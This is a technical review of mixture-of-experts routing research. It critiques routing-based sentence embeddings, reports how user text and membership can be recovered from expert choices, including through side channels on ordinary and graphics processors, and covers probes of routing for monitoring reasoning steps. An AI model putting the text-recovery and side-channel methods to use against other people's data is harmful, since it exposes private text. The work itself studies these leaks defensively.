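In the combined score s_h + α s_r, s_h is the similarity of the hidden states, s_r is the similarity of the routing embeddings, and α is the weight given to routing. Suppose one pair of sentences has a hidden-state similarity of 0.8 and a routing similarity of 0.5, while another pair has 0.7 and 0.9. With α = 0.2, the scores are 0.90 and 0.88, so the first pair ranks higher. With α = 1, they are 1.3 and 1.6, so the second pair ranks higher. The order changes at α = 0.25.

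The two versions differ less than they seem to. If all hidden states have length H and all routing embeddings have length R, the cosine of the concatenated vectors is

(H² s_h + R² s_r) / (H² + R²)

This ranks pairs exactly as the weighted sum does with α = R²/H², so concatenation also weights the two signals, but the weight depends on the lengths of the vectors. Each layer's routing weights sum to one, so an OLMoE routing embedding has a length between 0.5 and 4, while hidden states have no such limit. With H = 10 and R = 2, α would be 0.04.

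Conversely, rescaling the hidden state to length 1 and the routing embedding to length √α before joining them turns the weighted sum into a concatenation. For tasks that compare texts by cosine similarity, the sum's advantage over concatenation therefore comes from how the two parts are scaled. Li and Zhou present this advantage as one of their main findings.

Classification and clustering usually need a vector for each text, but the paper says only that the sum can be adapted to each task, without explaining how. This omission matters because clustering contributed more than 40% of the sum's net gain over hidden states in Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE with the prompt. Qwen1.5-MoE's clustering score on one set of medical papers was 25.0 with hidden states, 16.5 with routing weights, 23.9 with concatenation and 34.6 with the sum.

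### What the scores show

The table gives the averages over the six types of task:

| Model and input | Hidden state | Routing weights | Concatenation | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE, bare text | 35.36 | 35.91 | 40.03 | 43.30 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, bare text | 35.18 | 29.46 | 39.35 | 42.25 |
| OLMoE, bare text | 36.26 | 38.10 | 41.03 | 42.69 |
| DeepSeekMoE, PromptEOL | 42.30 | 44.01 | 50.42 | 53.28 |
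| Qwen1.5-MoE, PromptEOL | 51.67 | 42.07 | 51.43 | 55.04 |
| OLMoE, PromptEOL | 53.72 | 42.38 | 52.73 | 55.16 |

When the model has a good prompt, routing weights alone are a weak embedding, trailing hidden states by 9.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and 11.3 in OLMoE. Across all three models, with and without the prompt, they scored lower than hidden states on classification, clustering and re-ranking, and higher on summarisation. However, the summarisation test is poor at distinguishing good embeddings from bad ones. GloVe, an older method based on fixed word vectors, scores 28.87 on it, while SimCSE, which was trained specifically for sentence similarity, scores 23.31.

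On bare text, the sum beat hidden states in all 18 combinations of model and task type. With the prompt, it beat them in 14. The exceptions were pair classification and re-ranking in Qwen1.5-MoE, and pair classification and classification in OLMoE. Concatenation averaged slightly lower than hidden states alone in these two models. The benefit of adding routing weights therefore depends heavily on how strongly they count in the combination.

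Li and Zhou also report that MoEE outperforms trained methods such as SimCSE. In their table, supervised SimCSE averages 53.53 and coCondenser, another trained method, averages 54.55. The sum version of MoEE beats both in Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE, but not in DeepSeekMoE. However, SimCSE here builds on BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, and OLMoE's hidden states alone already score 53.72.

Newer trained embedding models perform better. *LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen-3-4B with supervised training as an embedding model averages 64.9 over 41 MTEB tasks. Those tasks include retrieval, so this average is not directly comparable with MoEE's. On STS, where the tests are more alike, the trained model scores 82.3 and the best MoEE result is 74.6. In the MTEB leaderboard scores that *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) collected in August 2026, another trained model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, ranks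 first in English among the models compared.

### Why routing weights may do better on bare text

Without a prompt, routing weights scored higher than hidden states on STS and pair classification in both DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE. The largest gaps were on STS12, a collection of sentence pairs from 2012, where OLMoE scored 47.2 with routing weights and 21.5 with hidden states.

Hidden states may have done badly there because cosine similarity suits them poorly. The states of different tokens often share a large component, which can dominate the cosine. Suppose a state has three numbers, where the first is the shared component and the other two carry the meaning. The states (10, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 0) have the same meaning and a cosine of 0.989. The states (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have different meanings but a slightly higher cosine, 0.990. Without the first number, the cosines would be 1 and 0.

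Wang and colleagues found in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that some routers respond only weakly to this component. Routing weights could therefore produce better cosine similarities without containing any information that the hidden state lacks. Subtracting the average hidden state before computing similarities would be a simple test, but Li and Zhou do not include this baseline. The explanation is incomplete in any case, because hidden states did better on re-ranking, which also compares texts by similarity.

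Another difficulty with embedding text without a prompt is that the result depends on the text's last token. In one STS pair in the paper, about a woman putting flour on meat, the first sentence ends with the word "meat" and the second with a full stop. Their embeddings therefore come from two different kinds of token, which especially affects early routers because they respond strongly to the token itself. PromptEOL avoids this by giving every text the same ending.

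### A doubtful baseline in DeepSeekMoE

DeepSeekMoE gained the most from combining the signals. With the prompt, the sum scored 11.0 points higher than hidden states, compared with 3.4 in Qwen1.5-MoE and 1.4 in OLMoE. DeepSeekMoE was also the only model in which routing weights alone still beat hidden states with the prompt.

Both results depend on unusually low scores for DeepSeekMoE's hidden states. Their average for re-ranking is 38.13 both with and without the prompt, whereas the prompt raised every re-ranking score for hidden states in the other two models by 9 to 17 points. The scores for the three re-ranking datasets make the problem clearer:

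| DeepSeekMoE | AskUbuntu | SciDocs | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, bare text | 43.75 | 45.23 | 25.79 |
| Hidden state, PromptEOL | 43.75 | 45.23 | 25.41 |
| Routing weights, bare text | 41.97 | 42.65 | 23.21 |
| Routing weights, PromptEOL | 46.57 | 42.65 | 23.21 |
| Concatenation, bare text | 44.10 | 53.43 | 26.06 |
| Concatenation, PromptEOL | 50.66 | 72.63 | 36.65 |

Four of the six scores for the separate signals are identical to two decimal places with and without the prompt. On SciDocs, neither signal's score changes, but the score of their concatenation rises by 19 points. Concatenation has no adjustable setting, so the prompt must have changed at least one of the two vectors. Most likely, some of the scores in the PromptEOL rows come from runs without the prompt.

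A second odd value is in pair classification, where the prompt lowered the score of DeepSeekMoE's hidden states on one collection of tweets from 49.0 to 36.7 but raised the scores of Qwen1.5-MoE's and OLMoE's hidden states to more than 82. If DeepSeekMoE's hidden states had scored only 57.2 on this dataset, their overall average would have equalled that of the routing weights.

Replacing the two anomalies with scores close to those of the other models, 57 for re-ranking and 82 for those tweets, would raise the average for DeepSeekMoE's hidden states to about 49.2. The sum would then improve on the hidden states by about 4 points instead of 11, a gain similar to the one in Qwen1.5-MoE. The 26% improvement that Li and Zhou report for DeepSeekMoE with the prompt is therefore a poor guide to what routing weights add.

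### The choice of α

The preprint calls α a hyperparameter but gives neither its value nor the method for choosing it. Setting α to zero reproduces the hidden-state similarity exactly, so trying many values on the test data and reporting the best one for each task could never do worse than hidden states alone, and would usually do a little better by chance.

The results suggest that Li and Zhou did not tune α freely for each task. With the prompt, the sum scored 72.2 on pair classification in Qwen1.5-MoE, against 74.3 for hidden states. They could have avoided this loss by setting α to zero, or close to it, for that task. They may still have used the test scores to choose a single value, or one for each model. It would be safer to choose α on separate data and report how the scores change at nearby values.

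### Do the two signals contain different information?

Li and Zhou use comparisons in DeepSeekMoE to support their claim that routing weights and hidden states are complementary. They clustered texts with k-means, once using each signal, and compared the two sets of clusters. Normalised mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.29, and a version corrected for chance gave the same value. Word clouds of the clusters' topics also looked different.

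Both signals produce poor, noisy clusters in DeepSeekMoE, so their agreement could be as low as 0.29 even if they reflect the same information. MTEB scores clustering by V-measure, which is the same as normalised mutual information in its usual form. By this measure, the clusters from hidden states agree with the true topics at about 0.25, and those from routing weights at 0.18 to 0.20. The two signals thus agreed with each other slightly better than either agreed with the topics, although the two comparisons may have used different texts.

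The next comparison used the 6,216 sentence pairs that the paper counts in STS12 and nine different prompts. For every prompt, Li and Zhou ranked the pairs by hidden-state similarity and by routing similarity, then correlated the rankings:

| Rankings compared | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden states under two different prompts | 0.52 |
| Routing weights under two different prompts | 0.63 |
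| Hidden states and routing weights | 0.51 |

They interpret the correlation of 0.51 between routing weights and hidden states as evidence that the two capture "largely unrelated aspects of the data". But hidden states under two different prompts correlate at only 0.52, so by the same standard they would be almost as unrelated. Of the 81 combinations behind the 0.51, 72 differ in prompt as well as in signal. The correlation between the two signals under the same prompt would be more informative, but the paper does not report it separately.

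A standard correction from psychological testing gives a rough idea of how much the signals share. It divides the correlation between two measures by the geometric mean of their reliabilities, meaning how well each agrees with itself when repeated:

0.51 / √(0.52 × 0.63) ≈ 0.89

If differences between prompts were pure noise, the stable parts of the two rankings would correlate at about 0.89. That assumption is too strong, because the prompts concern different properties of a sentence, but the calculation shows that a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with two signals that mostly measure the same thing.

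### Errors that overlap

If routing weights and hidden states are complementary, they should also fail on different examples. On STS12, Li and Zhou counted a failure when a signal ranked a sentence pair too far from its position in the human ranking. For most of the prompts, more than half of the pairs that caused a failure did so for only one of the two signals. Li and Zhou conclude that combining the signals could improve results a lot.

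The two signals' errors can overlap strongly even if exactly one signal fails in half of the cases where at least one fails. Suppose each signal fails on 30 of 100 pairs, and both fail on 20. Each then fails alone on 10, so exactly one fails on 20 of the 40 pairs where at least one fails. When one signal fails, the other fails two times out of three, compared with 30% of the time overall. If the errors were independent, both would fail on 9 pairs and exactly one would fail on 42, or 82% of the 51 pairs where at least one fails.

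The choice of data also favours routing weights. They did better relative to hidden states on STS12 than on any other STS dataset, in all three models, with and without the prompt. When the prompt was used, they also did better relative to hidden states in DeepSeekMoE than in the other two models.

Li and Zhou add ten example pairs, five where only hidden states succeeded and five where only routing weights did. They suggest that hidden states are better for matching sentences with superficial changes, such as "5.30 p.m" and "17h30", while routing weights are better for matching paraphrases, such as avoiding a "catastrophe" and preventing a "disaster". This would fit the proposal that routing drops surface features. But the hidden-state examples also include a paraphrase that replaces "standards" with "norms" and "scarcely" with "hardly". Ten selected pairs cannot show which kind of similarity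 each signal represents.

Similar hidden states give similar router logits, so routing within one layer cannot clearly separate sentences whose hidden states are almost the same. Any information that routing weights provide beyond the final hidden state must come from earlier layers or from differences between final hidden states that barely affect their cosine similarity.

### Stability under different prompts

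The nine prompts were PromptEOL and eight others, each asking for one word to describe a different aspect of the sentence: its style, sentiment, tone, intent, complexity, subjectivity, type of language or grammatical structure. Li and Zhou measured how well each signal matched human judgements of similarity in five STS datasets from 2012 to 2016. Scores varied less between prompts for routing weights than for hidden states, especially in the first three datasets, and routing weights had a better average over the nine prompts.

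Most of these prompts do not ask about the sentence's overall meaning. When a prompt asks for the sentiment, the hidden states for "The film was wonderful" and "The soup is delicious" should be similar, since "positive" is the right answer for both. The human judges rated overall meaning and would have given this pair a low score. Part of the variation in hidden states is therefore a correct response to the prompt.

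Routing weights also gained less than hidden states from the PromptEOL prompt in two of the three models. PromptEOL raised the average for hidden states by 17.5 points in OLMoE and 16.5 in Qwen1.5-MoE, compared with 4.3 and 12.6 for routing weights. In DeepSeekMoE, the gains were 6.9 for hidden states and 8.1 for routing weights, but the doubtful re-ranking scores affect both figures.

Stability is useful for comparing texts collected with different prompts, but it is a disadvantage when the prompt is meant to determine which property the embedding represents. A fairer test of robustness would use several wordings of the same request, such as "means in one word" and "can be summed up in one word as".

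### One layer against all layers

Routing embeddings draw on every layer, whereas the standard hidden-state baseline uses only the last. Li and Zhou therefore tested other ways of extracting both signals from DeepSeekMoE with PromptEOL. The table gives the averages they report for the five STS datasets:

| Signal | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, final layer | 60.40 | 32.78 |
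| Hidden state, average over all layers | 55.03 | 56.34 |
| Routing weights, all layers joined | 61.18 | 46.03 |

They conclude that the last token consistently works best and that routing weights capture information that hidden states "alone cannot replicate". But in the table, hidden states averaged over layers do slightly better when all tokens are used. The second claim depends on one model, where routing weights lead by 0.78 points but are ahead on only two of the five datasets. For the other two models, averaging the individual dataset scores gives 68.7 for hidden states and 52.8 for routing weights in Qwen1.5-MoE, and 74.3 and 54.3 in OLMoE.

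The comparison also treats the layers differently. The routing embedding keeps each layer's values separate, but Li and Zhou averaged the hidden states. Because the residual stream is a running sum, this average favours what early layers contributed. Suppose a token starts as x and three layers add a, b and c. The states after the layers are x + a, x + a + b and x + a + b + c, and their average is

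x + a + ⅔b + ⅓c

The last layer's contribution counts only a third as much as the first layer's, and the average does not show what each layer added. A lower score for this average does not mean that hidden states from many layers contain less useful information than routing weights, since those hidden states include all of the routers' input.

A direct comparison would use the concatenated hidden states of all layers. For OLMoE this gives 32,768 numbers per text, against 1,024 for the routing embedding. A researcher could match the sizes by projecting each layer's hidden state onto 64 random directions and concatenating the results. If that vector worked as well as the routing embedding, the benefit would come from using many layers. A clearly worse result would mean that the routers' directions are more useful than random ones. Testing each layer's hidden state separately would also help,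 because the final layer may not be the best one for representing a sentence.

### Later work

Part of MoEE's gain may come simply from combining two imperfect views of a text. *ReverseEOL* (2026) describes a method that uses only hidden states. It embeds each text once in the normal order and once reversed, then combines the two vectors:

e = α e_forward + (1 − α) e_reversed

The best α was always 0.5 or 0.6, so the method uses a plain average and needs no tuning. It raised the average scores of mixture-of-experts models by 2.69 to 4.59 points and those of dense models, which have no routers, by 2.16 to 4.57. Adding routing weights to PromptEOL gave gains of 3.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and 1.4 in OLMoE. The two studies used different set-ups, so their results can't be used to rank the methods, but the dense models show that gains of this size do not require router outputs. Reversing the text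 requires a second pass through the model, whereas routing weights are available from the first.

*Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (2026) retests routing embeddings, hidden states and MoEE on MTEB tasks, using OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE. It reports that MoEE's performance drops significantly when the input text is corrupted, and that its own method does better. An embedding can therefore be stable across prompts but still degrade when the text itself is corrupted.

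Routing similarity has also been used to train embedding models. *TSEmbed* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds experts to a model that handles both images and text, so that different tasks interfere less with each other. Training such a model requires hard negatives, which are examples that resemble the right match but are wrong. To find them, *TSEmbed* joins the routing weights of all layers into a signature for each example and looks for examples with similar signatures. The routing weights only have to pick out useful training examples, and the model's final embedding can still come from its hidden states.

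## How much of the text can be recovered from expert choices

Sentence-embedding tests measure whether routing reflects the general meaning of a text. A stricter test is to reconstruct the exact text from the selected experts alone. In gpt-oss-20b, a trained decoder can recover about 90% of tokens this way.

### The capacity of a routing record

In each of its 24 layers, gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts for a token. The number of possible sets is

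(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 35,960

The router in each layer selects one of 35,960 possible sets of experts. Identifying that set takes at most log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15.1 bits, so the selections across 24 layers can hold at most 363 bits per token. Identifying one of the 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary takes at most 17.6 bits. A single layer has too few sets to give every token its own, but two layers have about 1.3 billion combinations.

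The information content is well below 363 bits because the model uses some sets of experts far more often than others. To account for this, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, estimated the entropy of each layer's choices. The estimates for the 24 layers add up to 206 bits, or about 8.6 per layer.

Even 206 bits is too high, because the choices in different layers are correlated. If two layers hold 9 bits each and share 5, together they hold 13 bits, not 18. Nuriyev and Kulp found that layers 1 to 7 share a lot of information with one another, while the layers around layer 11 share less with either end of the network. These estimates are rough because two layers have more possible pairs of expert sets than any practical sample can cover, and sparse samples make the shared information look larger than it is.

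Some of the remaining bits describe the context instead of the token. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compared the few tokens that occurred in all 18 of its groups of texts and found that the same tokens used different neurons inside the experts in different domains. Capacity therefore shows only that a routing record could identify a token, and experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

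### Recovering web text from gpt-oss-20b

Nuriyev and Kulp ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, split into 32-token chunks. For each token, they saved which four experts were selected in each of the 24 layers, but not the logits, the gate weights or the ranking of the four. Each token's record is therefore 768 zeros and ones, with 96 ones.

They then trained two decoders to predict the tokens from these records. One was a three-layer neural network that received the experts of a single token. The other, a sequence decoder, was a transformer that received the experts of all 32 tokens together and predicted the whole passage. On 10 million tokens that neither decoder had seen in training, the results were:

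| Decoder | Correct token ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, one token at a time | 63.1% | 80.3% | 84.3% |
| Sequence decoder, 32 tokens together | 91.2% | 94.3% | 94.8% |

At 91.2%, a 32-token passage contains about three wrong tokens on average, so a reader would usually understand it.

The sequence decoder has two advantages. First, language is predictable. Suppose the experts selected for one token fit "States", "Kingdom" and "Nations" equally well. If the decoder has already identified the preceding word as "United" and the next two as "of America", only "States" makes sense. Second, attention carries information from earlier tokens into later hidden states, so the experts selected for "America" may depend on the word "States".

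The experiment does not separate these two effects. Testing the decoder on randomly ordered tokens would remove most of the regularities of language. Comparing the decoder with a language model given the neighbouring words but not the missing token's experts would show how much of the text can be predicted from context alone.

The sequence decoder predicted 91.2% of tokens correctly, while the single-token network's top ten candidates included the correct token for only 84.3%. So for at least 6.9% of tokens, the decoder predicted the correct token even though it was not among the network's top ten.

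The 63.1% is the better estimate of how much can be recovered from one token's expert choices alone, although a stronger single-token decoder might raise it. The 91.2% describes how much someone could recover from a complete record of the expert choices for ordinary prose. Both figures apply to short passages. Nuriyev and Kulp did not systematically test longer ones, in which each token's routing may depend more on context. They also did not test a decoder on a model other than the one it was trained for. It would probably fail on a separately trained model, because experts are numbered arbitrarily.

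### A linear decoder can also recover words

Nuriyev and Kulp describe earlier results with logistic regression as limited, but they give no logistic regression score on their own data. The earlier results are from *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025), and the scores there are high.

Ding and colleagues recorded the experts that DeepSeek-V2-Lite selected while writing answers. The model selects 6 of 64 experts in each of 26 layers. Their logistic regression gives each possible token a score by adding up one learned weight for every selected expert, then picks the token with the highest score. They tried it on three sets of questions and answers:

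| Tested on | Trained on the same set | Trained on one of the other sets | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 93.6% | 67.8–72.2% | 92.6% |
| Medical questions | 91.5% | 76.0–79.3% | 91.7% |
| Financial questions | 91.9% | 73.4–86.3% | 91.4% |

Ding and colleagues attribute the drop in the middle column to specialised words that were missing from the training data. A classifier cannot predict a token it has never seen, so part of the drop is unrelated to routing.

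These scores are not comparable with the 63.1% from gpt-oss-20b, because the three sets contain only about 18,000 to 40,000 different tokens each and DeepSeek-V2-Lite's records can hold more information, at most 680 bits per token. But the scores show that recovering words from routing does not require a complicated decoder.

The classifier's mistakes suggest that similar tokens select similar experts. In the published examples, it replaced "house" with "home", "advancement" with "development" and 1999 with 1989. A separate test supports this. Of the model's 1,664 experts, 333 ran at significantly different rates for "I" and for a semicolon, but only 87 did for the digits 1 and 2. Those 87 experts still provide some evidence about which of the two digits the text contains.

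### Noisy and incomplete records

Nuriyev and Kulp tested how sensitive recovery is to errors by replacing a random fraction of the selections with randomly chosen experts. Accuracy fell as the fraction rose, but some text could still be recovered. Some robustness is expected, because replacing 10% of a token's 96 selections leaves about 86 intact.

Ding and colleagues measured the effect of more realistic errors. They inferred the selected experts from side channels, which are physical traces of a computation, such as the time a processor takes to reload a piece of memory. A method for ordinary processors correctly identified 99.2% of the selected experts, and the share of recovered tokens fell from 93.6% to 92.8%. A method for graphics processors identified 94.3% of the experts, and the share of recovered tokens fell to 82.5%.

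It is still unknown how much text can be recovered from the expert choices in only some of gpt-oss-20b's layers. Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure this, because they would have had to train a new decoder for each set of layers. The entropy of a layer's expert choices cannot replace this measurement, because it does not separate information about the token from information about its context.

### Why the router-blind finding is compatible with this

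Ye and colleagues found that the router-blind part of the hidden state holds more information about token identity than the router-visible part. But expert choices depend only on the visible part, so it must hold some information about every token that Nuriyev and Kulp recovered.

The two findings are compatible because Ye and colleagues compared the two parts, and the visible part can hold much less than the blind part but still enough to identify most tokens. Their probes also used one layer at a time and covered only the 100 most common tokens, while the decoders combined 24 layers and chose from the whole vocabulary.

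Part of the recovered information probably comes from the first and last layers, where Ye and colleagues found a smaller gap between the two parts.

Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, measured this more directly. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts per layer, write 851 complete programs in response to one request for a sorting function. They then compared the experts selected at corresponding positions in different programs. The table gives the Jaccard similarity for pairs of programs whose code differed in substance:

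| Layer | Same token | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 26 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 38 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Two random selections would have a similarity of about 0.016. The contrast between same and different tokens persists in every layer. It is greatest in the first layer, smallest in the middle and somewhat larger again near the end, which agrees with Ye and colleagues' result. In layer 14, two occurrences of the same token share about five of their eight experts, compared with about three for different tokens.

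Some of this overlap reflects the context, since all the programs do the same job. In 20 pairs of programs that branched from a common beginning, the routing similarity for identical tokens fell from 0.58 just after the branch to 0.29 two hundred tokens later. For different tokens it fell from 0.26 to 0.09, so identical tokens were still routed much more similarly than different ones.

The middle layers therefore still provide evidence about the token, at least in this model and on this task, and weak evidence from many layers can add up. If each layer's choice independently halved the list of possible tokens, 18 layers would be enough to identify one of 201,088, because 2¹⁸ is 262,144. Real layers are not independent, so the evidence accumulates more slowly. The logistic regression in *MoEcho* adds up evidence across layers in this way, and its success shows that the sum can identify words,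 but not how much the middle layers contribute.

The expert paths of Ye and colleagues look more abstract than a full routing record because they combine less evidence. A path from layer 8 to layer 16 contains one expert from each of nine layers, or at most 45 bits, and omits the layers where token identity is strongest. Even so, the groups in their related clustering experiment contained many repeated tokens. Such a group often leaves a short list of candidates with a similar function, but doesn't identify the exact word. The substitutions of "home" for "house" and "development" for "advancement" are errors one would expect from such a signal.

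A non-linear decoder may recover more text than a linear one, because it can learn that two experts together indicate a word that neither indicates alone. This explanation has the least support. Nuriyev and Kulp report no results for a linear decoder on the same data, so the size of any advantage is unknown, and Ding and colleagues recovered most tokens of narrower texts without a non-linear decoder.

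The evidence supports the claims that early routing depends strongly on the token and that combining layers can recover words. We can only infer how much of the 63.1% comes from the first layers, the middle layers or non-linear combinations. Training the same decoder separately on layers 1 to 7, 8 to 16 and 17 to 24 would help answer this.

### Routing records as sensitive data

Anyone who obtains a model's expert choices may be able to read the text it processed. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, has an option that returns the selected experts with each response, which Hayashi and colleagues used to collect their data. When several computers run one model together, their operators may also see the expert choices, even though they aren't meant to see the text. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend that companies protect expert choices as carefully as the text.

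Storing only an expert usage profile is safer but does not make the record anonymous. Ding and colleagues had a language model write prompts based on synthetic health records, then tried to identify which of 116 illnesses each prompt mentioned. They used only the number of tokens each expert processed. For short free-form prompts, they were right 56.5% of the time with DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 74.4% with Qwen1.5-MoE, compared with 0.9% for random guessing. With TinyMixtral, a small model that has only four experts per layer, they were right 9.5% of the time.

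This complicates proposals to use routing as a privacy-friendly way to monitor models. *RouteScan* (2026) describes a method for detecting harmful use from each expert's workload on a graphics processor, without direct access to prompts or answers. The operator doesn't have to store any text, but the workload data may still reveal what the text was about.

Routing can also help reveal whether a text was used to fine-tune a model. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a classifier based on the model's output probabilities with one that also received the average routing weight of each expert. When both classifiers wrongly flagged 1% of unused texts, adding the routing weights raised the share of fine-tuning texts detected by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points across all nine combinations of model and text type. Using how often each expert was selected, instead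 of its average weight, gave similar gains of 2.8 to 10.4 points.

Tan and colleagues also compared the router's directions with an equal number of random directions in OLMoE's hidden states. After two rounds of fine-tuning, the router's directions separated training texts from others with an AUROC of 0.661, compared with 0.594 for the random directions. The result was the same when they kept the router's weights fixed during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the hidden states and the router's outputs reflect part of that change, so the router does not have to memorise anything itself.

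Adding noise to the record reduced the leak but made the record less useful. With moderate noise, the gain in detection fell from 8.4 to 5.6 points, and the noisy record had a correlation of 0.92 with the original. With strong noise, the gain fell to 1.6 points and the correlation to 0.59.

The main consequence for interpretability is that a probe trained on routing records may detect particular words instead of the property it is supposed to measure, because the records contain much of the text's wording. Compressing a hidden state into a few expert choices does not remove this possibility. Studies of routing therefore need the same controls for wording as studies of hidden states, such as the text-only probes that Wang and colleagues trained in *Routes of Reasoning*.

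## Probing routing and hidden states for reasoning steps and errors

A developer monitoring a reasoning model needs to detect properties that are harder to find than individual words, such as whether the model is checking its work or has made a mistake. Hidden states contain some of this information, and several studies from 2026 tested how much of it remains in router outputs. In the study by Du and colleagues described earlier, probes for erroneous reasoning steps did slightly worse on the router's logits than on its input. *Routes of Reasoning*, by Wang and colleagues, makes a more detailed comparison.

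### Six kinds of reasoning step

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve 330 mathematics problems, ranging from school exercises to the AIME 2023 competition. They split its reasoning into 78,955 segments, each a sentence or clause. Another language model, GPT-5.5, read each full solution and gave every segment one of six labels:

| Label | Role in the solution |
|---|---|
| Planning | Suggests what to do next |
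| Execution | Works out something new, such as a calculation |
| Restatement | Says again what the problem or an earlier step already gave |
| Fact | Draws on outside knowledge, such as a theorem |
| Reflection | Doubts, tests or corrects earlier steps |
| Conclusion | Gives an answer or closes off part of the problem |

Each label describes a segment's function, which is not always clear from its wording. The same equation can be a new deduction, a recalled fact or a repetition. After a pilot with 20 solutions, the researchers revised the instructions so that GPT-5.5 would not label a segment as reflection just because it began with a word like "Wait". In the final data, 29% of reflection segments contain no expression of doubt, while 13% of execution segments contain one.

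The study does not report how often people would agree with these labels. Planning and reflection are especially hard to separate when a sentence contains both a doubt and a proposed check. Wrong labels would affect both the logit probes and the hidden-state probes, so they matter more for the absolute scores than for the comparison between the two.

### Equal scores with fewer numbers

The probes on both signals used the same tokens, data split and tuning procedure. The table gives macro-F1 for single tokens and for whole segments, where the researchers averaged the input over the segment's tokens:

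| Input to the probe | Numbers | Token | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router logits, layer 12 | 128 | 0.608 | 0.708 |
| Hidden state, best single layer | 2,048 | 0.658 | 0.743 |
| Router logits, layers 8 to 16 | 1,152 | 0.659 | 0.731 |
| Hidden states, layers 8 to 16, compressed | 1,152 | 0.657 | 0.736 |

One layer of logits is clearly worse than one hidden state. Nine layers of logits match it with 56% as many numbers.

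The last row tests whether the logits caught up only because they came from more layers. Wang and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce the hidden states of the same nine layers to 128 numbers each. For tokens, the difference between the logits and the compressed hidden states was 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 1.0). For segments, the hidden states were 0.5 points ahead (interval −0.2 to 1.4).

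The logits perform as well as the hidden states at a smaller size, but this is not evidence that they contain extra information, since the router computes them from the hidden state of the same layer. The logits did not beat the compressed states, as they should have if the router had isolated something that is hard to extract from hidden states with a linear probe.

The compression also puts hidden states at a disadvantage. Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variation, whether or not they help predict the labels. Without compression, the nine hidden states have 18,432 numbers per token, and a probe on all of them might score higher than 0.657. The result still shows that the directions a router uses retain about as much information on reasoning steps as the same number of the hidden state's main directions.

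Wang and colleagues do not report the same test for one layer. Compressing a single hidden state to 128 numbers would show whether one router scores lower, at 0.608, because of which directions it reads or only because it reads so few.

### How much of the score is wording

To test whether the probe on logits only recognised phrases such as "Let me" or "Therefore", the researchers trained segment probes on simpler inputs, with the same neighbouring context for each:

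| Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Router logits | 0.709 |
| Input embeddings | 0.624 |
| Word counts | 0.566 |
| Position in the solution | 0.124 |

Input embeddings are the tokens' initial vectors, before attention adds context. The word counts use TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that occur in most segments. Router logits outperform both, so the probe does more than detect typical words.

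It may still depend on phrases and sentence structure, which word counts and averaged embeddings mostly miss. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels from the text alone, so a good enough reader of the text could reproduce all of them. A small text classifier that uses word order would be a stricter baseline.

Another test left out the router outputs for the opening words. On segments of at least six tokens, the probe scored 0.693 with the whole segment, 0.626 with only the first five tokens and 0.677 without them. Most of the signal is therefore available after the opening. But because of attention, the hidden state at "right" in "Wait, let me check whether that is right" can still reflect the word "Wait". Removing that influence would require deleting the opening words from the text and running the model again.

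### Transfer to other subjects

A probe trained on mathematics could depend on mathematical vocabulary, so Wang and colleagues recorded expert selections for 330 problems from each of six datasets covering mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and common sense. For each kind of step, they took the ten experts whose use increased most in one dataset, then ranked the segments of another dataset by how often those experts ran.

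At layer 36, the average AUROC was 0.768. Reflection (0.863) and conclusion (0.811) transferred best. Execution (0.631) was not far above chance, possibly because carrying out a step looks very different in a proof and in a computer program. Without the first five tokens of each segment, the average across all categories fell to 0.725.

A trained probe transferred less well. Given how often each expert ran in four layers, it had a macro-F1 of 0.701 on new solutions from the same dataset and 0.561 on other datasets. Both are far above the 0.096 from always guessing the same label.

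These results show that the association between experts and reasoning steps is not limited to mathematics. Wording could still explain the association, because the same model wrote all the solutions and may use "Let me check again" in every subject. The transfer tests did not include hidden states, so they do not show whether routing transfers better or worse.

### Reconstructing readings of the hidden state

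Probes for six labels cover only a small part of what a hidden state contains. In *Beyond the Trace*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether routing can reproduce 64 different readings of the hidden state.

These readings come from the Jacobian lens, a method by Gurnee and colleagues. The lens uses a fitted linear map to carry a hidden state from a middle or late layer to the final layer, where every word in the vocabulary has its own direction. A high reading for "constraint" means the mapped state points in that word's direction, even if the model never writes the word.

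With one reading per vocabulary item, the result is too large and repetitive to monitor. Chen and colleagues reduced it in four steps:

1. They sampled 400 hidden states from the model's own reasoning.
2. They kept the few hundred word directions that were most prominent in these states.
3. They grouped directions with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and kept the first 64 groups.
4. They averaged the directions in each group to form one axis.

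The resulting readout, J64, gives each hidden state h a value on every axis:

J64(h) = A⁺(h − μ)

Here μ is the average hidden state on a few neutral sentences, and A is the matrix whose columns are the 64 axes. Its pseudo-inverse A⁺ corrects for the overlap between axes. The researchers named the axes only afterwards. Some names, such as caution, arithmetic or constraint, refer to reasoning. Another 26 axes mark the kind of text, such as digits or a non-English script.

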